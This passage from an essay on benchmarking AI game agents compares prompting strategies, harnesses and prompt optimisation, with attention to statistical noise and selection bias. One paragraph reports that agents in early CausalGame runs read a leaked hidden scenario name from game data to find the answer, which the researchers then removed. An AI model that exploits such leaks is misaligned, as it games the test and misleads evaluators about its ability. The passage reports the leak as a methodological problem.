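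Pickup rates are therefore safer to compare within a version than between versions. With shaping alone, Base picked up the message about as often as random play, and Reflection and Oracle did so slightly less often, so there is no sign that the new rewards guided any of them to it. With both changes, however, Planner picked up the message in 47% of plays, compared with 12% for random play, a lead of 35 points with a standard error of 5.

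Removing synonyms alone changed each strategy's goal rate by two points or less. Combined with shaping, it raised Planner's pickups from 27.5% to 47%, possibly because Planner can predict the reward for approaching the message only if it has identified which object is the message. The other strategies don't simulate future rewards, so identifying the message would help them less. Wong and colleagues did not test this explanation.

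They attribute the failure to deliver the message to collisions and the ten-step limit. With both changes, Planner picked up the message without delivering it in 38.5% of plays, but collided with an enemy in only 27.5%. So in at least 11% of plays, it picked up the message, collided with no enemy and still didn't deliver it, most likely because it ran out of steps. A longer limit might turn some of those pickups into deliveries, and so give Planner a lead on goals as well.

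## Whether the best strategy varies in other suites and newer models

The comparisons so far used small and mid-sized open models in four simple games. Other researchers have compared prompting strategies in board games, commercial video games and a text adventure, sometimes with much stronger models. The test is again whether the better of two strategies in one game does worse in another, by more than luck would explain.

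### Reasoning aloud and searching ahead

In *GameBench*, Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now several generations old, in nine board, card and social-deduction games. They picked obscure games so that the models' training data would contain few strategy guides for them. In the plain condition, the model received the rules, the position and the available actions, and replied with an action. Chain-of-thought prompting added one sentence telling the model to reason aloud about which action gave it the best chance of winning.

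The third method, Reasoning via Planning, searches a tree of possible futures. At each branch, the model predicts its own options, what the other players will do and the resulting position. The software then prompts the model to judge whether the action is good and whether it will win from there, and uses the probability of the model's answers as a score. Costarelli and colleagues searched two levels deep. By their rule of thumb, the search takes the compute of plain play multiplied by the depth, the number of actions and six. With ten actions per turn, that is 120 times the compute of plain play, compared with about twice for chain-of-thought.

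The agents played each other, a random player and a person. Each agent then got a rating b, fitted so that

P(i beats j) = e^b(i) / (e^b(i) + e^b(j))

Equal ratings mean even chances, and a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning.

| Game | GPT-3.5, plain | GPT-3.5, chain-of-thought | GPT-4, plain | GPT-4, chain-of-thought | GPT-4, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air, Land and Sea | 1.26 | 0.03 | −7.38 | 2.13 | 1.41 |
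| Arctic Scavengers | −0.05 | 0.22 | −0.12 | 0.27 | −1.25 |
| Are You the Traitor? | −1.84 | 2.42 | −2.73 | −0.19 | 2.94 |
| Codenames | −2.06 | 0.45 | −0.65 | 2.41 | 1.26 |
| Hive | 1.27 | −0.44 | −1.31 | −1.13 | −0.86 |
| Pit | 0.63 | 0.63 | −4.42 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Santorini | −0.01 | 0.53 | −0.08 | −0.53 | 0.62 |
| Two Rooms and a Boom | −2.51 | −2.76 | 0.62 | 1.22 | 2.51 |
| Sea Battle | −0.41 | 0.26 | −1.40 | 0.62 | −0.37 |
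| **Overall** | **−0.48** | **0.06** | **−0.89** | **0.16** | **−0.10** |

Chain-of-thought prompting helped GPT-4 in every game except Santorini. Based on the overall ratings, GPT-4 with chain-of-thought would beat plain GPT-4 about 74% of the time. With GPT-3.5, it helped in five games, made no difference in Pit and lowered the rating in three. Those three drops are weak evidence of harm. In Two Rooms and a Boom, GPT-3.5's average score per match rose from 0.27 to 0.33 even though its rating fell. In Hive, the average fell from 0.80 to 0.60, but those averages could come from just five matches each, in which case they would differ by a single result.

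The search did worse than chain-of-thought overall. Costarelli and colleagues suggest that errors compound because the model predicts each new position from one it has already predicted. But each method did better in four games, and they tied in Pit. *GameBench* also lists no average score for the search in Air, Land and Sea, Codenames or Pit, so its ratings in those games may not be based on any matches. The search did better in four of the other six games. The number of matches varied a lot between games and opponents, because Costarelli and colleagues favored quick games and the random player, which cost nothing to run. The results therefore suggest that the best method varies between games, without showing it firmly for any pair of games.

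### Reflection and planning in commercial video games

*Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared four strategies in 12 video games, with 3 to 20 plays per result. The model chose an action directly, after reflecting on its past play, after planning a subtask, or after both reflecting and planning. The table gives GPT-4o's scores in ten of the games, as a percentage of the maximum, with the standard deviation between plays.

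| Game | Action only | Reflection | Planning | Reflection and planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ace Attorney | 49.9 ± 13 | 85.3 ± 1.5 | 52.7 ± 0.5 | 52.8 ± 0.5 |
| Her Story | 64.2 ± 5.2 | 61.5 ± 0.4 | 59.4 ± 5.7 | 62.0 ± 4.9 |
| Pokémon Red | 33.3 ± 0 | 36.1 ± 4.8 | 33.3 ± 0 | 38.9 ± 9.6 |
| Darkest Dungeon | 93.4 ± 1.5 | 85.2 ± 10.3 | 82.0 ± 8.6 | 91.6 ± 2.5 |
| Minecraft | 0 ± 0 | 50.0 ± 0 | 13.0 ± 0 | 50.0 ± 0 |
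| Stardew Valley | 34.5 ± 29.9 | 15.6 ± 4.5 | 54.9 ± 20.2 | 81.4 ± 4.8 |
| StarCraft II | 50.0 ± 57.7 | 0 ± 0 | 50.0 ± 57.7 | 100 ± 0 |
| Slay the Spire | 24.7 ± 9.2 | 41.3 ± 19.6 | 35.3 ± 9.2 | 36.0 ± 25.5 |
| Baba Is You | 20.0 ± 0 | 20.0 ± 0 | 20.0 ± 0 | 20.0 ± 0 |
| 2048 | 5.6 ± 1.5 | 3.5 ± 2.9 | 6.0 ± 5.5 | 7.0 ± 5.7 |

The best strategy differs between games, but several of the leads could easily be luck. Acting directly came first in Her Story and Darkest Dungeon by about two points, which is within the spread of the scores. In Pokémon Red, the agent scores by reaching storyline events, up to 12 per play. The figures fit a total of 14 events over three plays for the combined strategy and 13 for reflection, so the lead there may be a single event.

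A reversal between two games is the clearest evidence in any of these suites that the best strategy depends on the game. Reflection alone beat the combined strategy by 32 points in Ace Attorney but lost to it by 66 points in Stardew Valley, a farming game scored by profit. Both gaps are more than ten times their standard errors, even if each score comes from only three plays, so they are far too large to be luck.

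The Ace Attorney result may still depend on a single scene. Planning and the combined strategy scored almost the same, and their scores hardly varied between plays. Perhaps the agent failed at the same point each time, and reflection alone got it past that point. Testing a second courtroom case would show whether reflection helps across the genre or only in that scene.

Park and colleagues also tested Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, and found no comparable benefit from the longer strategies. They suggest that extra steps make the prompt too complex for a small model, and Wong and colleagues suggested much the same for the SmartPlay games. But in six of the 12 games, Llama scored the same with every strategy (zero in five games and 20 in Baba Is You), so those scores give no evidence about which strategy suited it best.

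### The cost of picking the winner

For each game, Park and colleagues chose the strategy they judged most effective for GPT-4o and used it for all 15 models on Orak's leaderboard. This raises two problems that need different remedies.

The first is that the best of several noisy results is usually too high. Suppose that four strategies are equally good, with a true average score m, and that a researcher plays each one n times. If single plays have a standard deviation of σ, each observed average has a standard error of s = σ/√n. An individual average is as likely to be too low as too high. The highest of the four is too low only if all four are, which happens one time in 16. If the errors follow a normal distribution, then

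expected value of the best average = m + 1.03 × s

With two strategies the factor is 0.56, and with 16 it is 1.77, which matters for software that tries many prompts automatically.

If σ is 20 points and n is 4, then s is 10 points. Four strategies that all have a true average of 50 will typically score about 40, 47, 53 and 60. A researcher who reports the winner's 60 overstates its true average by 10 points and may also wrongly conclude that the winner is 20 points better than the weakest strategy. With 25 plays each, the overstatement would fall to about 4 points.

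If the researcher picks the best-scoring strategy separately for each game, each game's score is about 10 points too high on average, and so is the average over the suite. Adding games reduces only the random error, to about 2 points for a suite of 12, so the result looks precise even though it is too high by about five times that error. Choosing one strategy for the whole suite, by its average over all 12 games, reduces the overstatement to about 3 points.

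Using separate plays to choose a strategy and to test it removes the bias. In the example, the researcher would use the 16 plays only to choose a strategy, then play the chosen one 16 more times and report only the new results. Luck in the first set doesn't affect the second, so the new average will be about 50, with a standard error of 5. The test plays should also use new levels or random seeds where the game allows it, because the strategy may have won by suiting the levels used for selection. The new plays give an unbiased score for the chosen strategy, though it may not be the best one.

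Orak probably used the same plays to choose a strategy and to report its score. In at least eight games, GPT-4o's leaderboard score is identical to its score in the strategy comparison, down to the standard deviation. The resulting inflation can't be large in Stardew Valley, where the chosen strategy scored consistently, but it could be larger in StarCraft II, where the figures fit four plays per strategy. If four strategies each had a 50% chance of winning each game, there would be a 23% chance that at least one won all four. The two scores do differ in Slay the Spire, where GPT-4o averaged 36.0 with the combined strategy in the comparison and 23.6 with it on the leaderboard. Both standard deviations are above 20, so the drop alone is weak evidence of inflation, but it shows how much a score can change on a new set of plays.

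The second problem is that the strategies may suit GPT-4o better than the other models. Fresh plays would not fix that, because they could confirm that the combined strategy works best for GPT-4o even if it makes another model play worse. GPT-4o tied with the newer GPT-5 on the leaderboard at an average rank of 3.6, just behind Gemini-2.5-pro at 3.5. In StarCraft II, where both used the strategy chosen for GPT-4o, GPT-4o won every game and GPT-5 won a quarter of its games. GPT-5 may simply be worse at StarCraft II, but the leaderboard can't rule out that a different strategy would have suited it better. A fairer test would give each model the same number of selection plays to find its own strategy, or give all of them one simple, untuned strategy.

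### Agents and single prompts in newer models

Evidence from 2026 shows that the choice of method can change the ranking of much stronger models. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on 14 versions of a drone-design game. The agent divides armor among a drone's parts, tries out designs on up to 200 drones and then submits one design, which the game tests on 1,000 more. The score is the percentage of those 1,000 that survive. Submitting the initial design unchanged scores about 49, and the best possible design scores 78 to 85, depending on the type of scenario.

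The obvious design is often the wrong choice. In one family of scenarios, a working antenna gives off signals that attract enemies, so the best design leaves the antenna unprotected and lets storms destroy it. The flight records mislead the agent because they cover only the drones that survived.

Each model played every version three times in each of two modes. In prompting mode, it received the available data all at once and wrote code to analyze the data, test designs and submit one. In agent mode, it worked over many turns, explained its reasoning before each action and had to test at least one design before submitting. The table gives average survival over the 14 versions for eight of the models.

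| Model | Agent mode | Prompting mode | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-High | 59.0 | 60.0 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.5-High | 67.8 | 58.3 | +9.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.0 | 67.6 | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | −3.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2 | 64.5 | −6.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 64.6 | 66.2 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 66.9 | 67.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 49.5 | 59.9 | −10.3 |

Agent mode did better for 18 models and worse for 11, with one tie. Its average advantage was less than one point, but some models gained or lost much more. Judging by the spread between plays, each difference has a standard error of about 2 to 2.5 points. GPT-5.5-High's gain and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's loss are each about four times that, so neither is likely to be luck, even with 30 models compared. Qwen3.7-Max's difference is well within the noise, and agent mode was ahead in seven of its 14 scenarios.

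Model rankings also depend on the mode. GPT-5.5-High ranks third of 30 in agent mode but 21st in prompting mode, while Claude Opus 4.7 ranks ninth in agent mode and first in prompting mode. A leaderboard that used only one mode would mislead anyone who planned to use the other.

The scenario mattered less than the model. Averaged over all 30 models, agent mode led by 7.1 points in one version of the antenna game, where the flight records contain a trend that reverses within subgroups. In the other 13 versions, the two modes scored within three points of each other. This is only a weak test of whether the best method varies by game, because all 14 versions involve designing drones and differ far less than Ace Attorney and Stardew Valley do.

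Chen and colleagues warn that this is not a controlled comparison, because the modes also differ in their tools, reply format and limits on actions. The choice of agent software also affects the score. On five models, they tried OpenCode, a coding agent that keeps its own notes and files. It averaged 67.4, compared with 61.3 for prompting and 60.5 for the standard agent mode. A researcher who had tested only the standard agent on those five models would have concluded that working over many turns doesn't help.

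Tools can also give one method an unfair advantage. In early runs, some agents found the scenario's hidden name in data the game's software returned, and the name hinted at the trap. This raised survival in the affected plays by 18.5 points on average, about twice GPT-5.5-High's gain from agent mode. Chen and colleagues removed the leak before collecting their main results. Otherwise, agent mode could have seemed better at design because it made the answer easier to find.

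### Do the differences shrink as models improve?

The best strategy may differ for newer models. Chain-of-thought prompting instructed GPT-4 to reason before acting, but many recent models do this without being told. If a prompting strategy helps mainly by supplying a habit the model lacks, it should matter less once the model has learned that habit in training.

CausalGame gives this idea little support. The gap between modes shrank from Kimi K2.5 to K2.6 but grew from GPT-5.2-High to GPT-5.5-High. The GPT-5.5 result held at all three levels of reasoning effort that Chen and colleagues tried, with agent mode gaining between 6.6 and 9.4 points.

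Whether the gap between modes is smaller for stronger models depends on how the 30 models are ranked. Among the ten with the best prompting scores, the gap averages 1.6 points, regardless of which mode scores higher, compared with 3.8 for the other 20. But this ranking leaves GPT-5.5 out of the top ten, because its performance depends so much on the mode that its prompting scores are low. If each model is ranked by its better mode instead, the gap averages 3.1 points for both groups.

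*Playing With AI* (Gerrits, 2026) tested versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on Zork, a 1977 text adventure in which the player explores underground ruins and collects treasure. Neither a more detailed prompt nor extended thinking, a setting that lets the model reason for longer, clearly improved their scores. The basic prompt told the model only that it was playing Zork and should reply with commands. The detailed prompt added the goal, the main commands and advice from the game's manual. Each model played five times with each prompt, for up to 500 moves. The models averaged less than 10% of the 350 available points, and the best reached about 75, so they had plenty of room to improve.

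Five plays per prompt are too few to rule out a useful effect, as Gerrits acknowledges. If the detailed prompt raised a model's average by a full standard deviation, comparing five plays with five would detect it only about three times in ten. The models could also draw on their earlier chats, so advice from a detailed prompt might have carried over into a later game meant to use the basic one, which would hide a real difference.

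The detailed prompt may also have contained little that was new to the models, since Zork is famous and its commands are simple. It mostly explained how to play, whereas the hint booklets that helped GPT-5 so much in TextQuests get players past particular puzzles. A strong model may benefit greatly from information it could not easily work out, even if general advice helps it little.

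## How much of the score comes from the software around the model

A harness can raise a score by preserving what the model has already worked out, without adding information the way the hint booklets in TextQuests do. This matters a lot in ARC-AGI-3, where agents aren't told the rules or goals and have to learn both from their own earlier moves.

### Two harnesses for the same games

ARC Prize tests models on these games in two ways. The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every company's models, that carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer designed for long conversations. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders can't read, and compacts a conversation that has grown too long by replacing it with a summary.

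*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) compares the two on the semi-private set. ARC Prize keeps these games unpublished but has to send them to the companies whose models it tests. The scores use Relative Human Action Efficiency, so they reward finishing levels in few actions. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model reasons before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
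|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The adapter raised the score by 36 to 60 points and lowered the cost at every level. With the Standard harness, Astra gained 24 points between medium and maximum effort, but with the adapter, more reasoning made almost no difference. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result with the Standard harness. ARC Prize runs each test once, so luck may explain the differences of a point or so within the adapter column, but it is very unlikely to explain such a large gap between the harnesses at all four levels.

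Solving more games can lower the cost, since an agent that gets stuck keeps using tokens, but it doesn't explain all of the reduction. Astra solved 167 combinations of game and effort level with both harnesses, and TNW reports that on those the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times faster.

### What the model loses between moves

OpenAI had found a similar effect about five weeks earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to two features of the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, so the record of moves became incomplete too.

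An agent might work out after ten moves that touching a red tile sends it back to the start. If it doesn't write this down, it loses the conclusion by the next move. It then has to infer the rule again from the record of moves, and later it may not have that record either.

OpenAI ran the same model with retained reasoning and compaction, two settings it also uses in its products. The score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. It reasoned less before each action because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. OpenAI published only the combined effect on the score, so it isn't clear which setting mattered more. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later found a larger gap in the same direction.

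People can easily mistake a gain from the harness for a gain from the model. After Astra's launch, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the semi-private games. TNW, which had made the same comparison, points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

### How the harness changes the ranking

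In the latest results, a better harness raised some models' scores much more than others', so the choice of harness can change the models' order. ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to 20 November 2026, lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results that ARC Prize released in December, gives much lower scores for the same models with the Standard harness. *Results* doesn't name the harness used for each score, but Claude's 97.72% is so far above its Standard score that it almost certainly comes from the adapter.

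| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the Standard harness and trails it by two with the adapter. A two-point difference between single runs is weak evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is better, but the 11-point lead has certainly disappeared. With the adapter, all four models score too close to the maximum for the games to show which is better. Each company also has its own adapter, so each score in the adapter column measures a model and its adapter together.

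The harness accounts for about 80% of the variation among the table's eight scores, and the model for about 10%. The rest arises because the adapter helps some models more than others. This split is rough and depends heavily on which models are in the table. Adding GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores on the public games, 13.3% and 38.3%, changes the split to about 30% for the harness and 66% for the model. The harnesses are much the same as before, but Sol is far weaker than the other four models.

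This may help explain why a broader comparison found that the model mattered more. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) summarises Exgentic, a study in which Bandel and colleagues ran five agent architectures with five models on six benchmarks, without customising how the agents solved the tasks. Among closed models, the choice of model explained more of the variation in overall performance than architecture did, although architecture still made a difference for a given model. All five architectures were existing agents, so even the weakest may have been less of a handicap than a harness that discards the model's reasoning.

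### Nvidia's AVO

Some developers have built much more than an adapter around the model. In August 2026, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system, Agentic Variation Operators (AVO), scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3's public games with Claude Opus 5, completing all 183 levels. The agent plans, acts and evaluates the results in a loop, using tools and persistent memory. A supervisor program monitors its progress and can intervene when it stalls. NVIDIA first used AVO to speed up programs that run on graphics chips, and says it changed only the environment-specific tools and evaluation for the games.

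NVIDIA describes this as a rise from a 30% baseline, which matches the 30.16% that ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports for the model at high reasoning effort. But ARC Prize tests models for its verified leaderboard on the semi-private games, while AVO played the public ones, which any developer can study. The two scores therefore come from different games as well as different software.

There is no simple way to correct for the difference in games. ARC Prize considers the public games harder, which would mean the comparison understates AVO's contribution, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. When ARC Prize checks outside submissions, it accepts a difference of up to 15 points between the two sets. The difference in games therefore probably doesn't explain most of the 70-point gain, but it does make 70 points an unreliable estimate of what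 AVO adds.

The comparison also can't show which parts of AVO were necessary. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has a reported score of 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that keeps the history of play in an external log and retrieves the relevant parts. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% with only its adapter. Perhaps most of AVO's gain came from better memory and little from the supervisor. NVIDIA could check by removing one part at a time, or by testing Claude Opus 5 on the same games with only retained reasoning and compaction.

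### Open models in the ARC Prize competition

The ARC Prize 2026 competition tested how well an open model can perform with a harness on limited hardware and without internet access. Faisal reports that a team called Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. The team had earlier won the competition's first milestone prize for a small open model that treated each game as a coding problem and played by writing and running Python. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard with one graphics card and nine hours of computing. The entry uses an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Frieder compressed to fit the hardware.

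In Frieder's system, the agent tests its ideas about a game with short batches of actions. It records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files. These files survive when the model's context fills up, so the agent keeps its conclusions even if the harness can't keep the reasoning behind them. By comparison, ARC Prize listed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open model, at 5.81% in October. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models differ and Frieder also trained some of the model's weights by reinforcement learning, though not on the test games. Frieder credits the result to many design choices rather than one component.

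### One changed instruction in three environments

A harness built for ARC-AGI-3 may work only there, so Rodionov kept an agent's code, prompts and tools the same in three environments and changed one instruction. Besides ARC-AGI-3, he used AGI Maze, a collection of labyrinths with mostly hidden maps, and Terminal-Bench, a set of practical tasks that the agent solves by typing commands into a computer. The agent uses OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and a small script called the controller, which restarts Codex whenever it stops before the task ends.

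The Baseline version told the agent, "Continue working until you have completed your task." The Stop-and-report version told it to continue while it was confident, and to stop and report if it ran into a problem or was unsure. No person read the reports. The controller resumed the same conversation with a reminder of the goal, repeated the instruction and gave no advice about the task. The agent got the same reminder whenever it stopped in either version, so the Stop-and-report instruction mainly changed when the agent stopped and was reminded.

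Rodionov tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each at two levels of reasoning effort. Stop-and-report raised the average score on ARC-AGI-3 in all four cases, by 1.37 to 7.29 points. In AGI Maze, it raised the score in seven of eight comparisons, with changes from −0.20 to +5.23 points. On Terminal-Bench, the changes were small and had no consistent direction.

The AGI Maze result is better evidence because Rodionov didn't use results from that benchmark to choose the instruction. He developed it while experimenting with ARC-AGI-3, so its gains there may partly reflect selection. If the instruction made no difference, it would come out ahead in at least seven of eight comparisons about 3.5% of the time. Each average comes from only two or three passes through the full set of tasks, so the size of the gain is less certain than its direction.

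The general agent still did worse than one that Rodionov had designed for ARC-AGI-3. The specialised agent had no extra rules or solutions, but its software sorted observations by level and attempt, required the model to keep a written description of how the game worked, and handled resets, which restart a level. The general agent could have done all of this itself, since it had a file system, could write programs and had instructions explaining resets.

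To find out why the specialised agent did better, Rodionov moved one of these jobs into the general agent's controller. He told Codex to report when the game was over instead of resetting it, and the controller then reset the level and resumed the conversation. This recovered about 34% to 60% of the difference in score. The agent already knew the convention for resets, so a harness can help by making sure that an agent does what it can already do.

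However, besides changing who pressed the button, the reset test made Codex stop after every failed attempt and reminded it of the goal each time. More generally, Stop-and-report did better in the games but also used more tokens, and Rodionov didn't compare the versions at equal token use. He notes that the experiments can't show whether the gains came from better use of information, extra reasoning, or reasoning at different times. Giving the Baseline agent as many tokens as Stop-and-report, perhaps by interrupting it at random moments, would help to separate these explanations.

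Another experiment found that giving a model more history doesn't always help. Before some labyrinths, the agent worked through seven tutorials with open maps. These lowered GPT-5.5's later scores with both instructions and at both levels of effort. They helped GPT-5.6 Sol at the lower of its two levels, but had smaller, mixed effects at the higher one. GPT-5.5 may have applied habits from the open maps to labyrinths where it couldn't see the walls, or the long conversation may have distracted it, but Rodionov didn't test either explanation.

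### Three ways to choose the agent

Rodionov's general agent stays the same in every environment. Researchers could instead choose the best agent for each game, or let a program improve the agent's prompts using the rewards the agent earns, but each of these three methods measures something different.

| Protocol | What researchers may change for each game | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed agent | Nothing | How well does the agent do in a game that nobody prepared it for? |
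| Best agent per game | Prompts, memory, tools or control logic | How well can the model do when people choose a suitable setup? |
| Prompts optimised on reward | Prompts, through a fixed automatic procedure | How much can the agent improve through practice without changing its weights? |

Using a fixed agent comes closest to testing general capability, because the agent has to work out how to approach each game by itself. The test is still of one particular agent, so if the fixed prompt is badly suited to a model, a low score may reflect the prompt.

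A model is more likely to play as well as it can if researchers choose the best agent for each game. Orak did this by picking a prompting strategy for each game, and *lmgame-Bench* makes it easy by letting researchers switch modules such as memory on and off. The resulting score is useful to someone who knows which task they need done and has the resources to prepare for it. It doesn't show how well the agent would play an unfamiliar game, because people have already worked out what kind of agent each game needs. The score is also too high if researchers use the same plays to choose the agent and to score it.

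### Optimising prompts on reward

An automatic procedure can replace the person who writes the prompts. In *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents*, Fernandes, Fehring and colleagues (2026) tested their procedure, Reward-driven Automatic Prompt Optimisation for Agentic systems (RAPOA), on BALROG's BabyAI tasks with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model.

Their agent makes two calls to the model at each step. A descriptor picks out what matters in the observation, and an action selector then chooses a move and updates a short plan. The plan is the only thing the agent carries from one step to the next. The optimisation works like this:

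1. The agent plays 20 newly generated episodes.
2. A language model called the behaviour analyser reads some of them. It lists problems in order of severity, says whether the descriptor or the action selector is to blame for each, and suggests a correction.
3. A second model call, the mutator, rewrites the prompt of the part at fault.
4. The changed agent plays the optimisation episodes. Its average result has to beat the current agent's by more than a set margin, such as 0.05.
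5. If it succeeds, it has to beat the current agent again by the same margin on 20 separate selection episodes, which stay the same throughout.
6. The procedure keeps a change that passes both tests and starts again with new episodes. If the change fails, it tries the next suggestion.

RAPOA is a more careful version of Oracle, Wong and colleagues' strategy of rewriting rules of thumb between episodes. It looks for the cause of a failure before changing anything, and it requires much stronger evidence than a single higher return.

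The second test filters out many lucky changes. Suppose the current agent succeeds half the time and a new prompt makes no difference. Over 20 plays each, the new version would be more than five percentage points ahead about 32% of the time. If the two tests were independent, it would pass both about 10% of the time. Some useless changes would still get through over 20 cycles, and the prompts could gradually come to suit the selection episodes. For the final score, Fernandes and colleagues therefore used 20 further starting positions and played each six times.

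The largest gain was in PutNext, where the agent must put one object next to another. BALROG's standard agent never succeeded, while the optimised two-part agent succeeded in up to 72.5% of plays (87 of 120). Across all five BabyAI tasks, optimisation raised the two-part agent's average success rate from 65.5% to 79.2% when it started from prompts that already contained guidance on the tasks.

The 0% and 72.5% scores come from different agents as well as different prompts, so better wording doesn't explain the whole rise. But the two-part agent also did very badly at PutNext without optimisation, so dividing the work between two calls can't account for most of the rise, and the rewritten prompts must have contributed a great deal.

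Some of the gain from the optimised prompts may not have come from practice. Fernandes and colleagues gave the analyser and mutator a description of the environment's physics, including the limits on movement, but withheld it from the agent that played. The mutator could put these facts into the prompts. If it did, the reward helped select useful facts but did not supply them. Giving the same description to the unoptimised agent would show how much of the gain came from knowing the rules and how much from learning how to use them.

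A high score after optimisation is also weak evidence of how well an agent would do in games outside the training set. Fernandes and colleagues tested the prompts on new layouts, so the agent didn't just learn one room, but the tasks were of the same kinds. To test general improvement, researchers could optimise prompts on some tasks and then try them unchanged on others. Rodionov ran a small test of this kind with AGI Maze, using a person in place of the optimiser.

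### Which comparison is fair

OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about what a comparison of models should hold constant. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's results by saying that it uses a standard approach without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. If every model runs with the same software, a company can't gain an advantage by spending more on its own software.

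A shared harness also keeps its developers' knowledge of the games out of the score. When ARC Prize tested outside harnesses on games that the harness developers had not seen, a model that scored 97% in one game could still score 0% in another. A score from the first game alone would have credited the model with what the developers had worked out.

That objection is much weaker against retained reasoning and compaction, because neither setting contains anything about the games and both are available to ordinary developers. OpenAI argues that its models learned to work with their past reasoning during training and can use it in ChatGPT and Codex. A harness that discards the reasoning therefore tests them in conditions that most users never encounter. OpenAI recommends evaluations that use the same settings as its products.

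Comparing models with people is another reason to preserve a model's reasoning between moves. ARC Prize aims to follow the same procedure for people and AI, but a person remembers why they made their last move. A model using the Standard harness remembers this only if it writes good notes.

ARC Prize could reply that a capable agent should be able to write good notes. Claude Fable 5.2's lead with the Standard harness may reflect a real strength that matters whenever a model has to work with unfamiliar software. But the Standard harness still measures note-taking as well as learning and planning, and the same software can disadvantage some models more than others.

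ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores side by side, and its policy states that the harnesses "answer different evaluation questions". Someone choosing a product should give more weight to the score with the developer's own settings. The Standard score is better for tracking how well models manage with minimal help, as long as nobody compares one model's Standard score with another's adapter score.

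A fair comparison of agents with optimised prompts also requires equal practice. It would be unfair to compare a model that had hundreds of practice plays with one that had none, even if both used the same harness in the final test. Researchers could give every model the same optimiser and amount of practice, then test the resulting agents on new levels, but this would take many plays. RAPOA's 20 cycles need at least 400 plays for each optimisation, not counting those that test new prompts. At that rate, preparing one model separately for each of AI GameStore's 100 games would take at least 40,000 plays.

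## Many games briefly or a few games at length

Researchers who can pay for only a limited number of plays must choose between testing many games once or twice each and testing a few games enough times to see whether an agent improves and which of two prompts works better.

### How to divide 100 plays

Suppose that a researcher picks G games at random from a large collection, and an agent plays each one n times. The agent's average score estimates its average over the whole collection, but luck affects it in two ways. The chosen games may suit the agent unusually well or badly, and the agent may play them better or worse than it normally would. If scores have a standard deviation of σ_game between games and σ_play between plays of the same game, then

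variance of the suite average = σ_game² / G + σ_play² / (Gn)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Let σ_game be 30 points, σ_play be 20 points and the total number of plays be 100. With five games played 20 times each, the variance is 900/5 + 400/100 = 184, and the standard error is about 13.6 points. With 50 games played twice each, the variance is 900/50 + 400/100 = 22, and the standard error is about 4.7 points. The second term is 4 in both cases because the total number of plays is the same. If adding games requires no extra resources, the best division is therefore to play 100 games once each.

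The reverse is true for comparing two prompts within one game. If each prompt gets n plays, then

standard error of the difference = σ_play × √(2/n)

This is 20 points with two plays each and about 6.3 points with 20 plays each. In the table, each prompt has its own budget of 100 plays.

| Games | Plays per game | Standard error of the suite average | Standard error of the difference between two prompts in one game |
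|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30.1 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 20 | 13.6 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 5 | 7.0 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 2 | 4.7 | 20.0 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.6 | 28.3 |

With 50 games, the researcher knows the agent's overall level to within about nine points either way. But in any single game, a prompt that adds 20 points is hard to tell from one that adds nothing, because the standard error of the difference is also 20 points. Checking whether the best prompt changes between two games means comparing two such differences, which raises the standard error to 28 points. A suite can therefore have enough games to rank agents overall but far too few runs per game to show which strategy suits which game.

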